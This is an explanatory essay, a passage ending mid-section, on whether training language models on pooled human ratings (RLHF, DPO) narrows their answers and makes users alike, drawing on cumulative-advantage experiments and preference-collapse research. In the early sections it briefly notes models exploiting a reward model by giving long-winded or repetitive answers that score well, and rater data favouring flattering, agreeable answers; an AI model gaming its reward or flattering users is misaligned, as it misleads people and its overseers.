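# Does training on pooled human ratings make language models and their users more alike?

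## How human ratings train a language model, and what can become more alike

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's opinions of its answers. Raters look at pairs of answers and pick the one they like better. A second model learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer, and the developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and most large developers have used some version of it since.

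The score pools many people's judgements into one number. This raises the worry that chatbots trained this way may give whatever answers most people find acceptable, and that their users may come to write and think more like one another. Whether answers or users are growing more alike is a separate question from whether human ratings are the cause, though the two are easily confused. Answers could grow more alike for reasons that have little to do with ratings, because rating is only one of several stages in making a chatbot.

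### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. Given some opening words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Later training changes the probabilities, which can change how much the answers vary.

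Base models know a great deal but make poor assistants. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then goes on to produce off-topic text about executive orders, online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives only the name and the dates of the president's two terms.

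Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that conversion. The developer continues training the model on example conversations, and it learns to imitate the answers in them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other language models. Two assistants that learn from the same model's answers may sound alike even before they are trained on human ratings.

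But imitation has limits. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that good example answers are expensive and that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct example to copy. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

### Ratings and the reward model

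To collect comparisons, the developer shows a rater a prompt with two answers and asks which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale, which doesn't allow ties, and then reduced every mark to A or B for training. An answer wins if the rater prefers it to the other one, even if it is incorrect or poor.

Developers of the best-known models mostly use professional raters, whom they hire through data companies and give long written instructions. A "human rating" therefore mixes the rater's own taste with the developer's guidelines, and Lambert considers it an open question which of the two raters actually follow. He also lists unintended biases in the data toward longer answers, certain formatting, and answers that flatter readers or agree with what they already believe.

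From the comparisons the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer one score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it wins about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores three points more, it wins about 95 percent of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change any prediction.

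The pooling happens at this step. Liu and colleagues note that the standard form of the formula treats all raters as if they shared one way of choosing. A disagreement between two groups of people can therefore affect the score in the same way as the wavering of one typical person. If 70 of 100 raters firmly prefer answer A and 30 firmly prefer B, the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 points higher than B. It would learn the same difference from 100 raters who all lean slightly towards A and would each pick it seven times in ten.

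Statisticians have proposed fixes, including estimating each rater's reliability separately and building reward models that take the rater's background into account. These fixes need data that record which rater made each choice. PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, records this, but many datasets do not. Richer data would not settle the more basic question of what the score should measure. Liu and colleagues ask their fellow statisticians whether it should reflect the average preference, a subgroup's preference, an individual's preference, or some compromise among them.

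### Training on the score

The developer then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats for many rounds.

If the only aim of training is the highest average score, the best a model can do is put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the others. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and treats it as a flaw in the objective itself. The reward model is also only an estimate of what people like, and a chatbot trained too hard to maximize its score ends up giving answers for which the estimate is wrong, such as long-winded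 or repetitive ones that score well despite reading badly.

Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The full objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference model, which is usually the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers the model being trained gives, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model to get a higher score.

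This penalty is smaller for dropping answers than for adopting ones the reference model rarely gave. If a model drops every answer except one that the reference model gave 40 percent of the time, the penalty is 0.92β. If it always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand times, the penalty is 6.9β.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies the probability the reference model gave to an answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. If answer A scores one point more than answer B and β is 1, the ratio of A's probability to B's rises 2.7-fold. With β at 0.5, it rises 7.4-fold. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, with the reference model as the prior belief and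 the reward as the evidence. On this reading, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single answer. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows in which direction training pushes the model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, aims for the same ideal model in fewer steps. Since the ideal model follows from the scores, the scores can also be worked out from the ideal model. An answer's score equals β times the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y), plus a constant. The constant is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The resulting formula contains no separate score, so the developer can train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model or rounds of trial and error. DPO still assumes that one scale of quality, common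 to all raters, underlies their choices.

### How far laboratories still use human ratings

By 2026, the classic recipe above is one part of a longer process. Two substitutes for the human rater are now used alongside it.

One is the AI judge, a language model instructed to compare or grade answers. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 with constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. More recently, developers have had judges grade answers against a rubric, a checklist written for the particular prompt. AI judges appeal to developers partly because they cost less. Lambert, in a revision of September 2026, estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and an AI verdict less than a cent.

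The other substitute is a reward based on an automatic check. A program tests whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code runs, without using anyone's preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly this way, then added a final round that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Liu and colleagues regard such rewards as a complement to RLHF, because no program can check tone, style or helpfulness. Poems, advice and contested opinions also have no single correct answer to check against, and a loss of variety would matter most there.

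The leading companies have made only part of their current practice public. Lambert calls the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and reports that the industry often treats human data as a "moat", an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, confirms that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection". It also describes training towards the values in the company's constitution, but gives no proportions.

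OpenAI has disclosed less on this point. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for European regulators, lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It does not mention ratings or reward models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model attributes some of the model's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not specify whether people or programs do the grading.

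Human ratings still go into at least some of the leading models, but nobody outside the companies knows how large a share they make up. If a commercial chatbot's answers are monotonous, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is human raters, AI judges, example answers or something else. Researchers who want to separate these causes use open models, whose training stages they can compare one by one. But according to Lambert, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and many teams without a large budget use AI feedback instead. A study of "preference training" in an open model may therefore well be measuring the effect of an AI judge's preferences.

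It is also unclear whether AI judges would leave more variety. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise but considerable bias. Noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but a steady bias does not, so training on a score can exploit it.

### Five things that can become alike

"More alike" can describe at least five different things.

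- One model's answers to one prompt. Somebody asks a chatbot a hundred times for the name of a new café and counts how many names come back.
- One model's answers across prompts. A wedding speech and a cover letter differ in content, yet they may share their turns of phrase and the way they are built.
- Different models' answers to the same prompt. Chatbots from rival companies may all propose the same café name.
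- Users' texts. Essays or stories by people who had a chatbot's help may resemble one another more than those by people who worked alone.
- Users' opinions. People who consult chatbots about politics or morals may end up closer together than they began.

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. Two chatbots could each repeat a single café name, but a different one. A thousand users could receive the same draft and each rewrite it differently, or they could copy its phrasing and keep their own views.

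A chatbot can persuade people without making their opinions converge. Suppose five people place themselves at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If a chatbot moves everyone up by one point, their average opinion changes but they disagree as much as before. If they instead move to 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5, the average stays at 5 and the spread halves, so their opinions have converged.

### Measuring likeness

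The simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. If a model gives four acceptable answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Dividing 1 by 0.30 gives the effective number of answers, about 3.3, which means the model is as varied as one that chooses evenly among 3.3 answers. An even choice among all four would give a collision probability of 0.25 and four effective answers.

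The same example shows how the training objective can affect variety. Suppose the reference model assigns these four probabilities, and the reward model scores one answer one point higher than the other three, which tie.

| Case | New probabilities | Collision probability | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Commonest answer leads, β = 1 | 0.64, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
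| Commonest answer leads, β = 0.5 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Rarest answer leads, β = 1 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.17, 0.23 | 0.27 | 3.8 |

Rewarding the most common answer makes a model's answers less varied, and weakening the penalty for departing from the original model reduces variety further. A modest reward for the rarest answer makes them slightly more varied than before. The effect on variety therefore depends on which answers raters favour and how strongly the developer trains the model toward them, not on the formula alone.

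Long answers almost never match word for word, so researchers measure how similar two answers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of whether they are the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines the general form of collision probability as the average similarity of two independent answers. Researchers often measure similarity by embedding distance. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the distance between two lists indicates how much the texts differ in meaning. The Vendi score converts the similarities among all pairs in a set of texts into an effective number of distinct texts, which is 1 if all of them are identical and equals the size of the set if no two have anything in common.

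These measures can give different results. For example, two replies can recommend the same film in different words, while essays with the same vocabulary can take opposite sides. Output diversity may therefore mean variety of wording, meaning or stance, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

A collision probability also needs a reference value. For an arithmetic sum, the right value is 1. For a survey question, Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it is supposed to represent. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective answers as the people do. They count any ratio above 1 as mode collapse, the usual term for a model concentrating on one or a few of the acceptable answers, and any ratio below 1 as the opposite fault, too much variety. Other studies compare a chatbot with its own base model. This is a better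 test of what training did but a poorer guide to what users lose, because some of the base model's variety is rambling.

### Four views and two questions

Researchers and critics have offered four accounts of what happens to the models. The first is that early popularity feeds on itself, as it does in markets for songs or books, so an answer that gets ahead by luck keeps pulling ahead. The second is that developers narrow what a model says when they pool human ratings and train the model to maximize them, especially if raters prefer familiar text to unusual text of equal quality. The third is that most of the narrowing comes instead from other parts of training, such as the example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The fourth is that the variety is still in the model, and a different prompt or a different way of drawing answers can bring it out. For users, the questions are whether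 people who work with these models come to write and choose more alike, and whether their opinions move closer together.

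## The view that early popularity feeds on itself, as in cultural markets

A few songs, books and films sell many times more than the average, yet the companies that sell them are bad at picking the winners in advance. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the example of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. One explanation for both facts is cumulative advantage, in which early success makes later success more likely because people buy what others have bought. If training on human ratings works like this, a chatbot may favour an answer because that answer gained an early lead by chance, even though people like the alternatives about as much.

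### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is two in three. After a second red, it is three in four.

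The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, because one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds a thousand. The share can settle at any value. When the urn holds 100 balls, every split from 1 red and 99 blue to 99 red and 1 blue is equally likely. Someone who saw only one urn, with 85 red balls, might well conclude that red had some advantage, and would have to start many urns to find out that it had none.

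### The Music Lab experiments

Real markets run only once, so nobody can check whether Harry Potter would have succeeded a second time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a small market, Music Lab, and running it many times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. A visitor picked a song by its title and the band's name, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it.

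A fifth of the visitors, the independent condition, saw nothing about other people's choices. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in this group. They randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where visitors could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs, similar visitors and download counts of zero.

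In the weak version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts beside them. In the strong version, they appeared in a single column ranked by downloads, with the most downloaded song at the top. Visitors to the worlds had about a 20 percent chance of playing the most popular song in the grid, and almost a 50 percent chance in the ranked list. For a song of medium popularity, the chance was about 7 percent in the grid and 5 percent in the list.

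Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market share in one world and its share in another. For comparison, they randomly split the independent group in half and measured the same gap between the halves. The figures below come from Salganik and Watts and from a later reanalysis of the data, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012).

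| Measure | Grid (weak influence) | Ranked list (strong influence) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality without counts (Gini) | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality in the eight worlds (Gini) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gap between two groups without counts | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Gap between two worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The gaps are in percentage points of market share. With 48 songs, the average share is only 2.1 percent, so in the ranked list a typical song's share differed between worlds by more than half the average. All the differences between visible and hidden counts are statistically significant by the usual standard, but the rise in unpredictability from the weak version to the strong one falls just short. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

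### How far a false start carries

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether songs falsely shown as popular would become popular. After a start-up period in two new worlds, they inverted the displayed ranking. The most downloaded song swapped its count and position with the least downloaded, the second swapped with the 47th, and so on. Visitors then downloaded the promoted songs more than their quality warranted. They also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the songs at the top of the list were now worse.

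But the effect of the deception was fading by the time the experiment ended. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed the 20 pairs in which the swap had promoted the weaker song and found that the weaker song's advantage shrank in every pair. Among later visitors, the song that had been moved from first place to last had about as many downloads as its replacement in one world (75 to 74) and many more in the other (99 to 58).

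He found the same drift in the original experiments. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the ranking of songs was closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the downloads than in the first. He argues that this happened because the earliest visitors had no counts to go by and missed many of the best songs, while later visitors mostly tried songs that others had already downloaded, which tended to be good. Van de Rijt accepts that visible popularity exaggerates differences in quality but doubts that it often reverses them for long.

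In 2009, Salganik and Watts published a replication that tested whether the results depended on the participants being teenagers. Their 2,930 recruits were older, more often male and more international than the teenagers, and each was assigned to one of two worlds or an independent group. Visible counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. The worlds differed less from each other than in the earlier ranked-list experiment, possibly because these participants each played about twice as many songs and so missed fewer good ones.

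### Does popularity change what people try, or what they like?

Krumme and colleagues separate each visitor's choice of a song to play from the decision, after hearing it, whether to download it. They conclude that the counts affected only the choice of what to play. Part of their evidence is that a song's power to attract clicks was unrelated to the share of listeners who then downloaded it. But this comparison comes from the independent condition, where nobody saw any counts, so it can't show directly that counts don't affect people's judgement of a song.

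Their simulation is better evidence. It is a Pólya urn with a few additions. A song's chance of being played depends on its title, its place on the screen and its downloads so far, while the chance that a listener downloads it after playing it stays fixed at the rate in the independent condition. The simulation came close to the real results, with an inequality of 0.52 in the ranked list against 0.51 in the experiment. Popularity could therefore have produced the Music Lab results without changing anyone's opinion of a song. When Krumme and colleagues extended the simulated market from 2,500 plays to 100,000, the differences between worlds without download counts almost disappeared, as expected of sampling noise, while those between worlds with counts fell by only about a third.

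Visible votes do seem to affect judgement in other settings. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, experimented on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. A single false up-vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. False down-votes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. The up-vote effect appeared in politics, culture and business, but not in economics, IT or general news.

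*Meta: social influence bias and the karma system*, a forum post that quotes the paper, notes that the site did not sort comments by popularity. Up-voted comments therefore didn't move up the page, unlike popular songs in the ranked list. Taylor (2013), in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little sign that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concludes that changed opinions explain at least part of the effect.

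### Raters work alone

Paid raters usually don't see one another's votes. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes how raters for Meta's Llama 2 also wrote the prompts. Most answers are new texts that nobody has rated before, so there is often nothing like a download count to show raters. This is close to Music Lab's independent condition, in which songs' success was more equal and more predictable.

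A reward model also uses votes differently from a music chart. A chart adds up downloads, so a song that nobody plays stays at the bottom however good it is. A reward model learns how often an answer wins when raters compare it with another, so a rare type of answer can still score high. If raters see that type only ten times and prefer it nine times, it gets a high score, though an uncertain one.

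So paid rating largely lacks the visible popularity that part of the Music Lab mechanism relies on. If popularity feeds on itself in training, it must do so another way, most likely through what the raters are shown.

### Raters judge only what the model produces

*The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning*, a 2026 blog post, argues that raters can't vote for answers they never see. Because rare answers hardly ever appear in the comparisons, the post argues, the data over-represent common ones, and training then makes those even more common. The post doesn't measure this effect in human ratings, and it acknowledges that common answers may be common because they are better.

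Developers do try to widen the choice of answers to be rated. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on how to select these answers, reports that Anthropic drew them from models at different stages of training in its 2022 work. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model more or less likely to pick unusual words. Still, the selection changes as the model does. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta updated the pool of models every week for its comparisons of answers about images.

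An experiment by van de Rijt resembles this situation, though it involved no language models. He asked 5,068 people to make seven choices, each between two options, such as two wallpapers, two songs or two invented presidential candidates. He gave the less-liked option in each pair a false head start of about 93 percent of the displayed votes. When people could see both options along with the votes, the better-liked option ended up ahead in all seven cases.

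He also had a smaller group of about 550 people choose only from the options that two earlier participants, drawn at random, had picked. If those two had picked the same option, the computer recorded it again without asking anyone. With this limit, the less-liked option won permanently in two of the seven cases. A rater who compares two answers drawn from the current model is in a similar position, because if the answers are alike, the rater has no real choice.

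A little algebra shows how much of this comes from exposure alone. Suppose option A makes up a share p of past picks, and people who see both options pick A with probability q. A's share of the new picks is then

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers the pairs in which both options are A, and the second covers the pairs that offer a choice. If A has 93 percent of past picks, only 13 percent of pairs offer a choice. If 60 percent of people prefer B, q is 0.4 and A's share of the new picks is 91.7 percent, so its lead shrinks very slowly. A's share grows only if q is above one half, so limited exposure slows the correction but doesn't reverse it.

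In the two cases where the less-liked option won, something had pushed q over that line. Among people who got a choice, 54 and 55 percent picked that option, compared with 40 and 31 percent, respectively, of people who had no information. Unlike raters, these participants could see the false vote counts. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect a poor answer with a large head start to persist for a long time, but much less reason to expect it to win permanently.

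In one reported case, a developer narrowed the selection from round to round. Up to the third version of Llama 2's chat model, Meta trained each version only on the previous version's best answers, as picked by a reward model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, an informal observation that the paper treats as a case of forgetting. It suggests that a model can lose abilities when its training answers come from too narrow a source, but it doesn't show that an early accident decided which answers survived.

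### How a modest preference compounds

Repeated training can make a model's answers much less varied even if luck plays no part. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts by giving each half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula puts A's score above B's by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.41), or about 1.5. If each later round starts from the latest model and measures the KL penalty from there, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, so after n rounds the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1.

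| Rounds | Odds of A over B | Share of A | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% | 1.0 |

After one round, the model gives A as often as raters prefer it. After five rounds, it gives A 88 percent of the time, although 40 percent of raters still prefer B.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They studied models trained on outputs that people have picked. For example, users of an image generator may choose one picture out of four, and the chosen pictures end up in the next model's training data. If people pick from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of this training have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β equal to 1/t. In the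 long run, the model produces only the top-scoring outputs.

Picking from fewer candidates slows this down. With two candidates, the formula from the previous section applies. A rises from 50 to 55 percent in the first round, instead of to 60, because half of the pairs contain the same answer twice. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that mixing in some of the original data at every round keeps the drift bounded.

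Whether the growth compounds in RLHF depends on which model each round starts from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, note that Anthropic's early work went back to the SFT model each time. In the example above, this would keep A at 60 percent however many rounds were run, because each round would multiply the same even odds by 1.5. Continuing from the latest model builds on earlier training, but it risks what Wolf and colleagues call entropy collapse, in which the answers become so uniform that later rounds have no differences left to learn from. Developers can also start from a blend of earlier models.

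The choice of β matters at least as much as the number of rounds. Wolf and colleagues set it to 0.0001 in their experiments, which used a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. With a penalty that weak, the ideal solution gives A almost all the probability after a single round. How far a real model moves toward A depends mostly on how long the developer trains it.

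### Why the winner is predictable, and where luck could enter

None of these calculations involves chance, so anyone who knows the raters' preferences, the value of β and the number of rounds can work out the result in advance. For the teenagers' ranked list in Music Lab, by contrast, Salganik and Watts calculated that even complete knowledge of people's independent tastes reduced the error in predicting market shares by only 16 percent.

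An early lead also matters much less in training than in the urn. Suppose the model at first gives B 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. A's odds start at 1 to 9, grow by half in each round, and pass even in the sixth. In a Pólya urn that starts with nine blue balls and one red, blue would keep its majority in the long run more than 99 percent of the time. A can overtake B because the reward model favours the answer raters prefer, whereas the urn favours whichever colour is already common. Compounding in training therefore produces inequality like Music Lab's, but not the same unpredictability.

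Real training is less tidy than the formula, and chance can enter at several points, including the sample of raters. If 60 percent of people prefer A, ten comparisons will still show a majority for B about 17 percent of the time, though a hundred comparisons will do so less than 2 percent of the time. If only 51 percent prefer A, a hundred comparisons will show a majority for B 38 percent of the time. Such an error compounds if the developer keeps training on the same comparisons, while fresh ones tend to correct it.

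Rare answers can also disappear by chance. An answer that the model gives once in a hundred times has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a hundred draws. If raters never see it, its score is a guess based on similar answers, and if the guess is too low, training makes the answer rarer. Later rounds of training multiply an answer's existing probability, so they can barely raise one that is practically zero, even if raters would have liked the answer.

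Training is also partly random. For example, the final layer of a new reward model starts from random numbers. This hardly matters when answers differ clearly in quality. But a request for a café name or the first line of a poem has hundreds of good answers that people like about equally, and small errors in the reward model could decide which of them gets an early advantage. Luck should therefore matter most in open-ended tasks. It would also matter more if raters could see one another's votes, or if users picked up phrases a model uses often and later rewarded them.

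### Different winners or the same ones

Comparing independently trained models, as Music Lab compared its worlds, is a way to tell luck from shared taste. If the winners are a matter of luck, different models should repeatedly suggest different answers, such as different names for a café. If the winners come from tastes that raters share, or from text that all the models learned from, the models should suggest the same name.

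Averaging songs' ranks across Music Lab's separate worlds evens out luck and shows the taste that listeners share. The grid and the ranked list drew their visitors from the same website, and the songs' average ranks across the eight worlds in each version had a correlation of 0.93. Between the teenagers' ranked list and the older group's, the correlation was only 0.52. An acoustic ballad, "Life's Mystery", finished in the bottom half in six of the teenagers' eight worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the older group's two.

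The cleanest test would be for one developer to train several models from the same base model in the same way, with new raters from the same pool and new random numbers each time. Comparing rival companies' chatbots is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. If the winners differ, luck could be the cause, or the companies' raters may have different tastes or follow different guidelines. If the winners are the same, luck is unlikely to be the main cause, but the similarity could come from the base models rather than the raters, because the companies train those models on much of the same text.

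## The view that ratings, once pooled and maximized, narrow what a model says

If independently trained models produce the same café name, chance can't explain much of the similarity, and the ratings are the next possible cause to consider. Researchers who hold ratings responsible disagree about how they reduce variety. Raters may prefer familiar text, training may turn a slight preference into a near certainty, or developers may lose variety when they combine the choices of people who want different things into one score. These explanations rest on different assumptions and suggest different remedies.

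### Raters may prefer familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after meeting them often, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters bring these habits to their work. They call the result typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text over unusual text of equal quality. They write the score that a reward model learns, leaving aside a noise term that cancels out, as

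r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y) is the probability that a language model gives that answer, used as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias toward typical answers. If α is zero, raters judge quality alone. With α at 0.57, an answer twice as probable as an equally good one scores 0.4 points more and wins about 60 percent of comparisons.

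The figure of 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the answer rated more helpful tended to be the more typical one, meaning the one more probable under a base model. α was 0.57 when they measured probability with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with a margin of error of about 0.07 for both. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points when its typicality relative to the other answer goes from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was slightly smaller, between 0.46 and 0.49.

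This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they favour it more than its quality warrants. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and tone, and clear prose may be both more probable and better. The analysis also has no term for length, although raters often favour longer answers. Part of α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for good writing.

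In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. These figures aren't adjusted for answer quality. In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people and still favored the more probable answer, so replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the bias.

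### From a mild bias to a single answer

The training objective can turn this mild bias into a severe loss of variety. Its exact solution multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(r(y)/β). If r(y) contains the term α · log π_ref(y), that factor contains π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Collecting the powers gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels, leaving the original probability raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, much as lowering the temperature does. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for requests with many equally good answers, such as jokes and stories.

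The table applies the formula to four equally good answers, with α at 0.57.

| Case | Probabilities | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 3.3 |
| β = 1, so γ = 1.57 | 0.48, 0.31, 0.16, 0.05 | 2.8 |
| β = 0.1, so γ = 6.7 | 0.87, 0.13, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.3 |

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and they suit a one-word reply much better than an essay. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The two are equivalent for a one-token answer. For answers of 200 tokens each, the whole answer's log-probability is 200 times the average, so α has to shrink by a factor of 200, and γ falls from 6.7 to about 1.03.

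The derivation also uses the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point of training. Developers usually start from the model after SFT, whose most likely answers may differ from the base model's. The bias then pulls answers towards what is common in ordinary text, which need not be what the SFT model produces most often.

The final version of *Verbalized Sampling*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, still gives typicality bias "a central role" in mode collapse. The HelpSteer test supports the existence of the bias but doesn't measure how much variety a model loses because of it. Measuring that would require comparing models trained on ratings with and without the bias.

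### How maximization magnifies a preference

Training can narrow a model's answers even if raters don't favor the familiar and the reward model is perfect. In the earlier example, raters preferred one answer to another 60/40, and ten rounds of training with β at 1 moved the model from an even split between the two to about 98/2. A single round with β at 0.1 has the same effect.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider an even closer split. If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and training has no penalty, the ideal model always gives that answer, and the other 49 percent have no effect on the result.

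Xiao and colleagues show that the KL penalty also distorts what the model says, because it ties the model to whatever the reference model already favoured. If the reference model gives an answer 90 percent of the time but only 40 percent of raters prefer it, one round of training with β at 1 lowers its share only to 86 percent. The closer the reference model is to giving only one answer, the less the raters can change. They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model practically ignores a minority's preferences.

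To see how common such lopsided starting points are, they drew random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the reference model gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is part of the reason. Every added word lowers a text's probability, so a short answer can be thousands of times more probable than a long one with the same content. Because the finding is about exact wordings, a model that looks nearly certain by this measure may still give answers on either side of a question.

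### Matching preferences instead of maximizing them

Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which makes the model's answers follow the raters' split. They drop the reference model and have training maximize

average of r(y) − log π(y)

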